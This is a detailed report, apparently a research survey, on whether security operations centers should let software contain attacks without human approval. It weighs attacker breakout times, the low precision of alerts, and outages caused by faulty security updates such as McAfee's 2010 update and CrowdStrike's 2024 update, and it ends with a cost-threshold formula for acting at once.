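The sample was small and came almost entirely from the Navy, most participants tried only two or three of the products, and the vendors had little time to tune them. Many of the faults in the tickets looked fixable, so a SOC that has adjusted its playbooks for years may have much better tickets. Tuning would probably also make investigations faster, so the study may understate the time SOAR can save. The study did not measure how long requests waited for approval.

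### How fast attackers move

Whether a delay of minutes or hours matters depends on what the attacker can do in that time. The most cited measure is breakout time, the interval between an attacker's first access and the move to a second system. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 the year before. The fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest's *2026 Annual Cyber-Threat Report* (2026) gives an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of 4 minutes.

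Breakout time is measured from when the attacker gets in, so detection and investigation use up part of it before anyone can request approval. CrowdStrike used to recommend that defenders detect an intrusion within one minute, investigate it within ten and remove it within sixty. *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) quotes Adam Meyers, who heads CrowdStrike's work on tracking attackers, as saying that this rule "is kind of dead". A team that meets the first two targets has about 18 minutes left before the average breakout, but in the queueing example, an analyst who is 80% busy takes 40 minutes to open the request.

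Many attackers take much longer to do serious damage than to reach a second computer. In the more than 750 cases behind Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), the median time from first access to data theft was two days. But the fastest quarter of intrusions reached data theft within 72 minutes, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier, and 22% took less than an hour. A three-hour wait for approval would therefore have been too long in at least a quarter of the cases and short enough in at least half, provided that the team had noticed the attack early. But teams often notice late. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that attackers investigated by the security company Mandiant had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them. A faster approval would change very little for intrusions like that.

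Mandiant also measured the time between a break-in and the moment when the intruder hands access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the handover needs no separate step. The 22 seconds is therefore not a measure of how fast attackers spread. The faster handover still makes it harder to put urgent requests first, because an alert about ordinary malware may be the only warning of a ransomware attack. Kutscher advises teams to treat such alerts as high priority, but if most requests are urgent, prioritizing them does little to shorten their wait.

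Attackers who use AI agents leave defenders even less time. *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (Coker, 2026) reports Microsoft's finding that AI had shortened the search for passwords, the spread through a network and the theft of data from days to minutes. Meyers told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500. At that rate, an agent could issue 250 commands while an analyst spends ten minutes on one ticket. In an attack on an Argentine healthcare organization, security controls blocked an agent's first attempt, and it switched tactics 29 seconds later. Within another 17 minutes it had taken five scrambled passwords from the server that controls sign-ins. A gate that requires separate approval for each blocking step would fall behind an attacker like this even if every approval came within a few minutes.

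These figures come mostly from companies that sell automated defenses. Palo Alto Networks and Mandiant see cases in which the victim called for outside help, so attacks that an in-house team stopped early are largely missing. The vendors' figures for defenders need even more caution. ReliaQuest's *Threat actors achieve lateral movement in as little as 4 minutes* compares an average containment time of 4 minutes using AI agents with 16 hours without automation, but the 16 hours would include all the manual work, so the comparison does not isolate the delay from waiting for approval.

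The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a nonprofit run by volunteers, published its response times after attackers broke into its ticketing system on September 21, 2026, and AI agents carried out the rest of the attack. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes. The first response took another 19 hours, while the team worked out a containment plan, and containment took nine more. The volunteers had to assemble in person, so a company with a staffed SOC should be faster. Most of the delay came from organizing people and deciding what to do, and a playbook written in advance could have saved much of that time even if it had required human approval.

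## Why most alerts were too uncertain to act on automatically

Few alerts come from successful attacks. If a SOC let software act on every alert, it would avoid the wait for approval, but most of the actions would be unnecessary and many would interrupt legitimate work. Precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, can be very low even when a detection tool is rarely wrong about any single event.

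### The base-rate problem

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the problem with a medical test. The test gives the right result for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Out of a million people, the test flags 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it also flags about 10,000 who are healthy. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. The share of people who have the disease is the base rate, and ignoring it is the base-rate fallacy.

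Malicious events are even rarer on a computer network. Axelsson imagines a site with a few dozen computers that record 1,000,000 events a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so 20 of the events are malicious. Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious events and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises about 20 true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day, so its precision is about 2%.

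In general,

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of malicious events that the detector catches, and f is the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of harmless events that it flags. With 20 malicious events in a million and a detector that catches 99% of them, precision depends on the false-alarm rate as follows:

| Harmless events flagged | False alerts per day | Precision |
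|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 66% |
| 1 in 450,000 | 2.2 | 90% |
| 1 in 5,000,000 | 0.2 | 99% |

To reach 90% precision, the detector can raise only about two false alerts a day. Catching more attacks would hardly help, because a detector that caught all 20 malicious events but flagged one harmless event in 1,000 would still have a precision of about 2%. This is why Axelsson calls the false-alarm rate the limiting factor for intrusion detection.

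If software isolated a computer after every alert in the first row, it would needlessly cut off each computer at this small site 20 or 30 times a day. An analyst could check some of the alerts first, although Axelsson expected that the person on duty would soon learn to ignore them all because so few were real.

Axelsson assumed these rates and did not measure them. Counting single events also makes the problem look harder than it is, because a SOC needs to catch only one of an intrusion's ten events to detect the intrusion. A detector that caught each malicious event with a probability of 30% would detect 97% of intrusions, if its misses were independent. Its designer can therefore make it much stricter, even though it will then miss most malicious events.

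### How many alerts came from real attacks

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured the share of alerts that came from real attacks at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has a nine-person SOC. They collected 115 million network monitoring alerts between 2018 and 2022 and sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 onward by cause.

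| Cause | Meaning | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|
| True attack | The attacker broke in or caused damage | 0.01% |
| Attack attempt | The attacker tried and failed | 27% |
| Benign trigger | The alert was correct, but the activity had a legitimate reason | 49% |
| Unknown | The researchers could not determine the cause | 24% |

The precision of these alerts is 0.01% if only successful attacks count as true positives, and at least 27% if failed attempts count too. The relevant figure depends on the response. Blocking an outside address makes sense even after a failed attempt, but isolating a server makes sense only if the attacker got in.

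Only 1,114 alerts came from successful attacks, and a single break-in in November 2021 apparently caused 1,101 of them. The attacker entered a server through a database account that had no password, and no alert came before or during the break-in. The attacker then used the server to scan other computers and guess passwords, which set off 1,100 alerts. The other alert came from the attacker's own address scanning the center's machines. An intruder who did less scanning and password guessing might have set off none. Despite their low precision, network alerts also missed four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022.

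The center is unusual because it runs open networks that researchers anywhere can connect to. The data also leave out alerts from EDR software, which may be more precise. But a commercial provider that monitored hundreds of customers' networks had a similar problem. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied more than 62 million of its network alerts, mostly from 2009 to 2018. Its analysts considered 1.2% of them worth a closer look, and 0.3% carried a significant risk.

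People discarded almost 99% of the alerts, and the analysts grouped those worth investigating into about 150,000 incidents. Even after this filtering, 16% of the incidents were false positives. Vermeer and colleagues count the other 84% as true positives, including incidents that the analysts labeled "not interesting". Only 9% of incidents carried a significant risk to the customer.

About 0.5% of the provider's 130,000 rules produced more than 80% of the alerts. The provider could not turn those rules off, because they also accounted for more than 80% of the incidents.

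### Correct alerts about permitted activity

Some alerts are wrong about what happened. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), a study based on interviews with SOC staff, describes a rule that looked for "drop table", a command that attackers use to delete data from a database. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale raised an alert. A better rule could distinguish a sales order from a database command.

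A benign trigger is harder to fix because the alert is accurate, but the organization permits the activity. For example, many companies knowingly run outdated versions of Java because older systems need them. A rule that flags vulnerable versions works as intended at these companies, but it raises many alerts that nobody will act on.

A better detector may not help when administrators and attackers leave the same records. Suppose an administrator runs a script at night that copies a program to 200 computers and starts it on each one. An attacker spreading ransomware from a stolen administrator account may do the same thing. If administrators do this 50 times for every time an attacker does, an alert about it has a precision of about 2%, however good the detector is.

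To tell the two apart, someone has to know whether the administrator planned the work. That information may be in a maintenance calendar or in a colleague's memory, but it is not in the records that the detector examines. Analysts gave Alahmadi and colleagues several examples of alerts that made sense only once they knew more about the organization:

- A customer was sending a lot of data to another company. It had recently bought that company.
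- A customer's network went quiet on a Friday. Friday was not a working day there.
- A SOC saw a surge of an unusual kind of network traffic. Another team had installed a new security tool without telling anyone, and even the network engineers at the next desks did not know about it.

Security teams can also lack context about their own members' activity. Yang and colleagues found that the most persistent "attacker" on their network, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a SOC member had set up to test the automatic blocking system.

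Outsourced SOCs have even less of this knowledge, because they see only what customers share. Some government customers classify their network diagrams, so the analysts who monitor those networks may never see the diagrams. In-house teams have gaps too. One participant in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) worked at a university where nobody could list all the machines, because each student was expected to bring at least four devices to class and researchers ran powerful computers under their desks.

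A SOC can write exceptions for the activity it knows about, but attackers can exploit each exception. If the SOC tells the detector to ignore the administrator's account, an attacker who steals that account can spread ransomware without raising an alert. Exceptions also go out of date when people change jobs or systems.

Some of the knowledge analysts rely on may be hard to write down. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026), 12 SOC employees reviewed real alerts from their own SOC. They correctly judged whether an alert was a real security problem in 83% of cases, but they rarely gave a correct justification. An engineer cannot put a reason into a playbook if analysts cannot explain it. The study was small, and the employees may have known more than they could say in an interview. Response agents can look for context in tickets and messages that older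 detectors ignored, but they also make mistakes.

### Whether false positives were the main problem

The title *99% False Positives* comes from one lead analyst, who told Alahmadi and colleagues, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven SOCs, mostly in Britain. They concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, so the figure does not mean the tools were wrong 99% of the time. Other estimates varied widely. One survey respondent said one alert in 100 was a real threat, and another said 50 in 200.

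In the survey, 14 of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives, and two disagreed. Eighteen agreed that detecting and analyzing possible attacks requires a human in the loop. Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that most SOCs distrust their alerts too much to allow automated decisions that could disrupt the business.

This caution can let attacks succeed. In 2013 attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target. Its new security tool had detected the malicious software and could have deleted it automatically, but the security team had turned that function off. A SOC in Bangalore passed the alert to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did not act on it.

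By contrast, Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 SOC analysts and managers, and 15 said that false positives were not a major issue. The most common complaint was poor visibility, meaning that the SOC did not know which devices were on the network or how they were connected. About 71% of the analysts and 60% of the managers raised this problem.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Kokulu and colleagues asked about SOCs where people review the alerts, and a false alert there takes a few minutes to handle until someone adjusts the rule. All of their participants made such adjustments, though one manager warned that eliminating every false positive would mean missing real attacks. One analyst, asked why a SOC should not fully trust its automation, answered "because of false positives". Poor visibility also causes benign triggers, since an analyst who does not know what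 a device is for cannot tell whether its behavior is normal. Both samples are small, and both teams found participants partly through personal contacts.

The best evidence on how automatic action changes the problem comes from *Alert Alchemy* (Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues, 2023), which reports interviews with 17 people at nine organizations who write or manage rules for detecting network attacks. Sixteen judged a rule partly by how many false positives it produced, and only three named missed attacks as a main concern. Most organizations used their rules only to raise alerts, and their staff worried mainly about the workload. Three organizations had used rules that block traffic, and all three worried most about false positives because a bad rule immediately cuts off legitimate users.

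Each of the three limited the damage differently. The first used only rules it had written itself, because commercial ones caused too many false positives. The second let most rules block traffic but set the error-prone ones to only raise alerts. The third, a government organization, gave up blocking altogether because blocking slowed the network and stopped legitimate traffic. One of its managers still worried about false positives after the change, but now because they tired out the analysts.

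Another organization, a supplier of rules, treated every use of an old file-sharing protocol as malicious because attackers can exploit it. Many companies still used the protocol legitimately, and the flood of alerts "broke everything", according to one employee. If the rule had blocked the traffic, those companies would have lost access to their shared files.

### Distrust of machine learning

Machine-learning detection tools learn patterns from data, so people don't have to write a rule for each attack. Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 security practitioners about these tools in *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*. Only two were security analysts; the others included engineers, developers, researchers and managers. Participants valued the tools for finding subtle patterns and missing fewer attacks, but considered false positives the biggest drawback. One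 said customers would throw out a tool if its false positives annoyed them.

Six participants would not rely on machine learning alone, especially where the software could respond automatically. One manager said, "I want a human to be the final button pusher". Another participant disliked tools that give confidence scores, because a score of 72% is not enough for an important decision.

Many participants also found it hard to learn why a tool had raised an alert. One compared machine learning to a car's "check engine" light, which shows that something is wrong but not what to do about it. Without an explanation, an analyst has to investigate from scratch before acting. Complicated rules can also be hard to understand, and when one raises an alert, analysts may have to find the person who wrote it and ask what it means.

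None of the rule writers Vermeer and colleagues interviewed said that replacing rules with machine learning would be an important improvement. This is weak evidence of distrust, since the interviews were about rules. One of the nine organizations was investing heavily in machine learning and tended to use it on standardized systems such as shop tills. A till does much the same thing every day, so unusual activity on it is more likely to be an attack than unusual activity on an office laptop is.

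### Detections that can reach high precision

Some alerts are much more reliable than others. EDR software can compute a file's fingerprint, a short code derived from its contents, and check it against a list of malicious files' fingerprints. A harmless file almost never has the same fingerprint as a malicious one, so a match is strong evidence unless the list is wrong or someone keeps the file for a legitimate reason, such as malware research. However, this method catches only exact copies, because even a slight change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, and attackers can make such changes.

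Practitioners in several studies described this trade-off between specificity and coverage. A rule that matches one unusual feature of one attack rarely flags harmless activity but misses new variants, while a broader rule catches those variants but also flags more legitimate traffic. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of a commercial SOC, found that rules significantly increased analysts' workload if they matched a general characteristic of attacks or did not distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. SOCs sometimes accept the extra work. One rule writer told Vermeer and colleagues that a false-positive rate of 50% could be worthwhile for a severe threat. That may be reasonable when an analyst reads each alert, but an automatic response to the same alerts would be wrong half the time.

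An indicator on a list of known threats can still be unreliable, because attackers abandon internet addresses and legitimate users may take them over. One analyst complained that a paid set of rules still contained addresses and other indicators that were three or four years old.

Combining several signals can also raise precision. Suppose the site in Axelsson's example adds a second detector with the same error rates, and acts only when both flag the same event. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both flag a harmless event only about once a day, and precision will rise from 2% to 95%. But if the second detector also flags 1% of the harmless events that the first one flags, there will be ten false alerts a day, and precision will be only 66%. An administrator's script could easily trigger both detectors, because it behaves like an attack.

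The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed trusted alerts that combined several sources more than alerts from a single tool, particularly when they had written the combining rule for their own organization. In the 2021 break-in in Illinois, the hacked server had 1,100 alerts in about four hours, while the average for a computer there was 0.14. A rule that combined alerts by counting them per computer could have flagged the server long before an analyst cut it off, three and a half hours after the break-in. It might also have flagged harmless machines, since the center's own logging systems contributed to a surge of alerts in early 2022.

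Waiting for a second signal also gives the attacker more time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that responding to every signal is costly because most are false alarms, but ignoring them makes the detector useless. It proposes policies that set a waiting time before the response.

Even rules that a SOC trusts enough for automatic action can have modest precision. From 2020, the center in Illinois automatically blocked addresses when an alert matched a high-confidence pattern. This handled 45% of its alerts without an analyst, but Yang and colleagues found that about 39% of these alerts were benign triggers, even with failed attempts counted as attacks. Whether that precision is good enough depends on how much harm a mistaken block does.

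## What happens when an automatic action is wrong

Blocking a harmless internet address often inconveniences nobody, but isolating the wrong server can stop a whole company from working. The harm from a wrong action depends on how many systems it affects, how much other work relies on them, how soon someone notices and whether anyone can undo it. A rough measure is the number of people who cannot work, multiplied by the hours until they can, plus any permanent damage. Those hours include the time to find and reverse the mistake.

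### One command, four targets

Suppose that software wrongly cuts off one of the following.

| Target | What stops | How people find out | What an undo command restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary laptop | One person's work | The user calls the help desk | Nearly everything |
| An executive's account | One person's work, and any decisions that wait for that person | The executive or an assistant complains | Access, but not a missed deadline |
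| A domain controller | Sign-ins across the company, if no other controller takes over | Many users report trouble at once | Nearly everything, if administrators can still sign in to give the command |
| A factory controller | The operators' view of the machinery, or the machinery itself | An alarm sounds or a production line stops | The connection, but not a spoiled batch or a damaged machine |

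A domain controller is the server that checks passwords and permissions on a Windows network. A factory controller is a small industrial computer that opens valves and runs motors, so a mistake there can injure someone. With an executive's account, holding back also carries risk, because an attacker who controls it can read confidential mail and give orders in the executive's name.

The harm from one mistake depends on the target, but a faulty automated rule repeats the mistake on every machine that matches it. An analyst who wrongly isolates one laptop might create five minutes of work for the help desk, while a rule that wrongly isolates 3,000 would create 250 hours if the laptops had to be released one at a time. An analyst who had to approve each isolation would probably become suspicious long before the 3,000th request.

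### The antivirus update that quarantined part of Windows

On April 21, 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent customers an updated list of known malware. The update targeted a virus called W32/Wecorl.a, but it also matched svchost.exe, a program that Windows uses to run many of its basic services. On computers with one version of Windows XP, McAfee's software treated svchost.exe as a virus and removed it from use. Some computers lost their network connection, and others restarted repeatedly. US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a US government notice, listed "a denial-of-service condition" among the symptoms, a term usually used when an attacker makes a system unusable.

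CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reports that about a third of Rhode Island's hospitals stopped treating emergency patients without traumatic injuries, and that hospitals postponed some elective surgeries. Police in Kentucky had to shut down the computers in their patrol cars. Reed's (2010) *Software update shuts down thousands of University of Michigan Health System* reports that nearly a third of the computers in the university's health system and medical school went down.

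McAfee said the error affected less than half a percent of its business customers, but would not say how many computers that was. IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses as high as 300,000, which is half a percent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed to protect.

The quarantine was reversible in principle. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* told users to install a correction from McAfee and then restore the program from quarantine. But a computer that kept restarting could not receive the correction over the network, so technicians had to go from machine to machine. IEEE Spectrum cites an estimate of 30 minutes of manual work per computer. One multinational had 50,000 computers caught in the restart loop, according to InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces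 Massive PC Cleanup*. At 30 minutes each, that company would have needed 25,000 hours of labor.

404 Tech Support's *Follow-up* (2010), written by an affected customer, reports a McAfee engineer's explanation of why the company's tests missed a bad update's conflict with Windows XP. A colleague had changed the test environment to match the systems of one government defense customer, and nobody changed it back. McAfee also had no quick way to withdraw the update because it had already copied the file to many servers. The company planned to add critical Windows files to an allow list and to test each update in three places before release.

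Customers could protect themselves by installing each update a few hours late, or by trying it on a few computers first. Either precaution delays the newest protection for most computers. Waiting also works only if someone else installs the update first and finds the fault, as the 404 Tech Support post pointed out.

### Two Defender errors that differed in how easily they could be fixed

A faulty update to Microsoft Defender caused a less harmful error on January 13, 2023. One Defender rule stops macros, small programs inside Office documents, from using certain Windows functions. After the update, the rule also matched ordinary shortcuts, the files that open programs from the Start menu or taskbar, and Defender deleted them. The programs remained, but many users could no longer find them.

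Woodgate (2023), in *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions*, explains that the error deleted shortcuts only for customers who had set the rule to block. Customers who had set it to audit, which records matches without acting on them, got only a few misleading log entries.

Microsoft's corrected update stopped the deletions but did not restore the shortcuts. Administrators had to run a separate script, which recreated shortcuts for many common programs and recovered others from Windows backup copies where those existed. Microsoft was still improving the script ten days later. On January 20, a notice from AppRiver (2023), which provides Microsoft's cloud services to businesses, still listed the status as "Restoring Service".

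A 2026 Defender error was easier for software to reverse. DigiCert issues digital certificates, which computers use to check who runs a website or wrote a program. After a security incident, it revoked 60 certificates, including several that criminals had used to make malware look legitimate. Microsoft quickly added a Defender rule to catch malicious certificates, but the rule was too broad. Underhill (2026) reports in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* that after an April 30 update, Defender flagged DigiCert's legitimate root certificates as malware and removed them from some computers. Windows uses a root certificate to verify many others, so without it Windows may distrust legitimate websites and programs.

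Microsoft's next update corrected the rule and, according to *Microsoft Defender incorrectly flagged DigiCert root certificates as malware* (Hanspal, 2026), should also have restored the certificates automatically. But some organizations had already taken the alerts for a real infection and rebuilt entire systems, and the update could not recover the days of work that people had spent responding.

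### Lockouts, and an undo tool that did not work

Microsoft's cloud account service, Entra ID, locked out users at many organizations in April 2025. According to a Microsoft statement in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the company had found it was storing some users' refresh tokens in its internal logs. It canceled those tokens as a precaution, but the cancellation accidentally generated alerts that the users' passwords might have leaked. Entra ID then treated the accounts as risky and blocked them, even though the passwords were safe.

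Users could unblock their accounts by resetting their passwords. Finding out what had happened was harder, because Microsoft's service health page showed no problem. TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that many administrators suspected false positives because the affected accounts had unique passwords. They still had good reason to reset the passwords, since ignoring a real leak could be much worse.

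A faulty link checker can do similar harm on a smaller scale. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) describes a September 2026 error that made Defender's link checker classify ordinary Google links as malware and block users from their search results.

The best-documented recent case began with a person's mistake. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects other companies' websites, runs a storage service called R2. On February 6, 2025, an employee handling a report about a phishing site stored on R2 disabled the service's front door instead of the one site. Cloudflare (2025) gives the timeline in UTC:

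| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:12 | The employee disables the wrong service |
| 08:14 | All requests to R2 begin to fail |
| 08:17 | The first critical alerts arrive |
| 08:42 | Engineers find the cause |
| 08:46 | They try to turn R2 back on, but the tool for doing so depends on R2 |
| 08:57 | A team with deeper access starts to restore it |
| 09:13 | Service returns |

Cloudflare's outage lasted 59 minutes. Engineers knew within minutes that something was wrong, but needed 28 minutes to find the cause and another 31 to fix it. A SOC that isolated its only domain controller could face the same problem, because administrators might need that server to sign in and release it.

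Having a person make the decision did not prevent this mistake. The employee could disable one of Cloudflare's own core services because nobody had configured the abuse-handling system to recognize and protect internal accounts. Cloudflare has since blocked such actions against internal accounts, which protects them even if everyone reviewing a case is wrong. It also began work on requiring a second person's approval when an investigator wants to go beyond the system's recommendation and disable a product.

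### How one vendor's error reaches many customers

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent an update to its EDR software that crashed Windows computers around the world, causing the largest outage associated with security software. The update contained new patterns for collecting data about possible attack techniques. Although no automated response caused the crashes, the outage is relevant here because an error in a vendor's detection rules or response instructions can reach customers through the same channel.

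CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. The update could refer to 21 pieces of information about an event, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never read it. The July update required a particular value, which made the software read past the end of its 20-item list. The software ran in the kernel, the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic check had missed the problem because it was also designed for 21 values.

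CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then it had reached about 8.5 million devices by Microsoft's estimate, or less than 1% of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. Many of them could not restart. Ten days later, about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

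CrowdStrike had released new versions of the main software in stages, starting with its own computers, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection updates skipped these stages because CrowdStrike wanted to react quickly to new attacks. After the outage, the company began sending detection updates to a small group of computers first and widening the release only if nothing went wrong. It also let customers choose when and where to install them, and made the software check the length of its list before reading from it.

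Microsoft required the security companies in its partner program to release updates gradually, and worked with them to move their products out of the kernel. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft announced a private preview of a platform on which security software can run like an ordinary application, so that a fault is less likely to crash the computer. Microsoft's *What's next* announced the general release of this platform for Windows 11 on November 17, 2026. Microsoft says the platform reduces dependence on the kernel, so some products may keep part of their software there.

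Moving security software out of the kernel has drawbacks. Pavel Yosifovich, a Windows specialist, told CIO Dive that software in the kernel can stop a program before it does anything, whereas software outside the kernel is notified only after the program has started. Malware can also interfere more easily with a security product that has no more privileges than the malware does.

Gradual releases also delay protection for the last customers to receive them. Cloudflare caused an outage on December 5, 2025, while protecting customers against a serious flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Engineers released the main protective change gradually, but they then turned off an internal testing tool that did not support it, using a system that updates every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025). That second change triggered an old programming error, and websites that accounted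 for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

The engineers had turned off the tool with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a rule that causes problems. They had used it safely many times, but never on this type of rule. After an outage on November 18, Cloudflare had decided to add health checks and quick reversal to its fast update system, but the work was unfinished. Emergency controls need the same testing as the systems they protect, because people use them in a hurry and may not have tried them in that situation before.

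### Evidence that a response destroys

A response can stop an attack but also erase evidence of it. Shutting down a computer clears most of its working memory, which holds running programs, open connections and sometimes the keys an attacker used to encrypt files. Reinstalling the system can erase files and logs that show how the attacker got in. If the DigiCert alerts had been genuine, the organizations that rebuilt their computers might have removed the malware without learning which password or software flaw the attacker had used, and the attacker could have used it again.

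Isolating a computer usually does less damage to evidence because the computer stays on and the security team can still examine it. Quarantining a file is better than deleting it for the same reason, and the surviving copy also lets an analyst discover that the file was harmless. A playbook can collect evidence before it acts, but the attacker can continue in the meantime.

Evidence can also disappear from systems that nobody meant to touch. During the R2 outage, Cloudflare's log delivery service filled up with records waiting for storage and dropped some of them to make room. Delivery jobs that sent logs to R2 lost up to 13.6% of their data, and other jobs up to 4.5%. Files already stored on R2 survived, but a customer under attack that morning could have lost part of the record of what the attacker did.

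### Responses that attackers provoke

An attacker who can make harmless activity look malicious may be able to turn an automatic defense against the people it protects. The simplest example is an account lockout. Many sign-in services lock an account after repeated wrong passwords. This slows down an attacker who is guessing, but it can also keep the owner out and interrupt their work, even if the attacker never guesses correctly or intends the disruption. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Exccessive Account Lockouts Detected* describes a rule that detects large numbers of lockouts, since they can be a sign of password guessing.

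The risk grows with the severity of the response and the ease of triggering it. An attacker gains little by triggering a lockout that expires after a few minutes, but much more by triggering a rule that disables accounts until an administrator intervenes. Limiting how many systems a rule can affect in an hour reduces the possible damage from both provoked responses and errors in the rule. Requiring human approval helps if the approver can recognize the deception, but a flood of false alerts can fill the approver's queue and delay the response to a real attack.

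Criminals also exploit errors they didn't cause. After the McAfee update, people searched the web for a way to repair their computers. eWeek's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach* reports that attackers steered these people toward fake antivirus software, and that 11 of the first 20 results in one search were malicious.

### Outages are easier to count than delays

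Supporters of automation can object that these cases are misleading, because people remember outages but don't count the losses from slow response. An outage has a start time and an identifiable cause, and a company has to apologize for it. If an attacker steals data while a request waits for approval, investigators may blame a stolen password and never mention the wait. The 2013 theft from Target is a partial exception, because news reports covered the security team's decision to turn off automatic deletion.

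Cloudflare's phishing work shows how much unseen harm automation could prevent. In the first half of 2024, Cloudflare resolved 37% of phishing reports automatically and took a median of 3.4 days to act on reports about phishing sites that it hosted. In the second half, with new software, it resolved 78% automatically and the median fell to under an hour. A fake sign-in page that collects ten passwords a day would collect 34 in 3.4 days but, on average, fewer than one in an hour. The actual benefit is unknown because Cloudflare measured delay, not stolen passwords. Nobody can identify the people whose passwords the faster takedowns protected, whereas the R2 outage, which began with the same kind of work, has a public timeline accurate to the minute.

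That contrast supports the objection, but wrong actions can go uncounted too. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, had added emergency rules during past attacks and left them in place. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* reports that the rules later blocked legitimate visitors with a message saying they had made too many requests. In the hour before GitHub removed the outdated rules, they wrongly blocked three to four requests in every 100,000. At that rate, a site with a billion requests a day would turn away 30,000 to 40,000 of them.

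GitHub learned of the problem from complaints on social media. Its engineers then had to compare logs from several systems, each in a different format, to find the rule that caused it. People notice within minutes when an error stops every computer in a hospital, but an error that affects a few visitors at a time can last until someone's complaint gets noticed. GitHub now plans to treat emergency rules as temporary unless someone documents a decision to keep them.

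The McAfee and CrowdStrike outages are also a poor guide to what a single SOC risks when it removes an approval gate. They caused so much damage because one error reached many organizations and left computers that people had to repair by hand. A playbook that isolates one laptop at a time, with a working release button and a limit on how many it can isolate, has neither problem. Without that limit, a playbook could still disable computers across one company, as McAfee's update did at thousands.

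Few organizations publish a report when they wrongly isolate a laptop or approve a containment too late, so public cases don't show how often either mistake happens. A SOC could work this out from its own logs if they also recorded what the attacker did between each request and its approval, and how long people waited for someone to reverse a wrong action. It would still miss users who worked around a block without reporting it.

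## Which actions lost their approval gate and which kept it

An approval gate prevents some mistaken responses but gives real attackers more time. Whether it is worth keeping depends on how likely the alert is to be real, how much damage an attacker could do during the wait, and how much harm a wrong action would do. Actions that do little harm when wrong lost their gates most easily. Some disruptive actions later lost theirs too, after a vendor had measured how often its alerts were right.

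### When acting at once beats waiting

Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the loss that an organization avoids by acting now instead of after approval, and C the cost of a wrong action. Software that acts at once does needless harm only if the alert is false, which costs (1 − p) × C on average. Software that waits gives an attacker more time only if the alert is real, which costs p × L on average. Acting at once is better when p × L is larger than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

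p > C / (C + L)

The figures in this table are invented.

| Target to isolate | L | C | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | $20,000 | $500 | 2.4% |
| Production server | $20,000 | $200,000 | 91% |

Isolating the laptop immediately is better than waiting for approval if more than 1 in 41 alerts is real. For the server, the threshold is 10 in 11. The formula omits the disruption from isolating a machine that an attacker controls, because the approver would order that isolation anyway.

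L grows with the length of the wait. If a request about the server arrives at midnight and nobody will read it until morning, L might be $400,000, and the threshold falls from 91% to 33%. A company might therefore reasonably require approval by day and let software act alone at night, as Darktrace's product allowed. L is also hard to estimate. If L for the laptop were actually $2,000, the threshold would be 20%.

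The formula suits incidents better than single alerts. The break-in at the Illinois supercomputing center set off 1,101 alerts, but isolating the server once would have been enough. Counting L once per alert would therefore greatly overstate the benefit of acting.

The formula also helps to judge the center's automatic blocking of outside addresses. If about 61% of the alerts behind those blocks came from attacks or attempted attacks, blocking at once was worthwhile as long as a wrong block did less than about one and a half times the harm that a prompt block prevented. That condition is easy to meet for an address that nobody at the center needs, but hard to meet for one that hundreds of researchers use.

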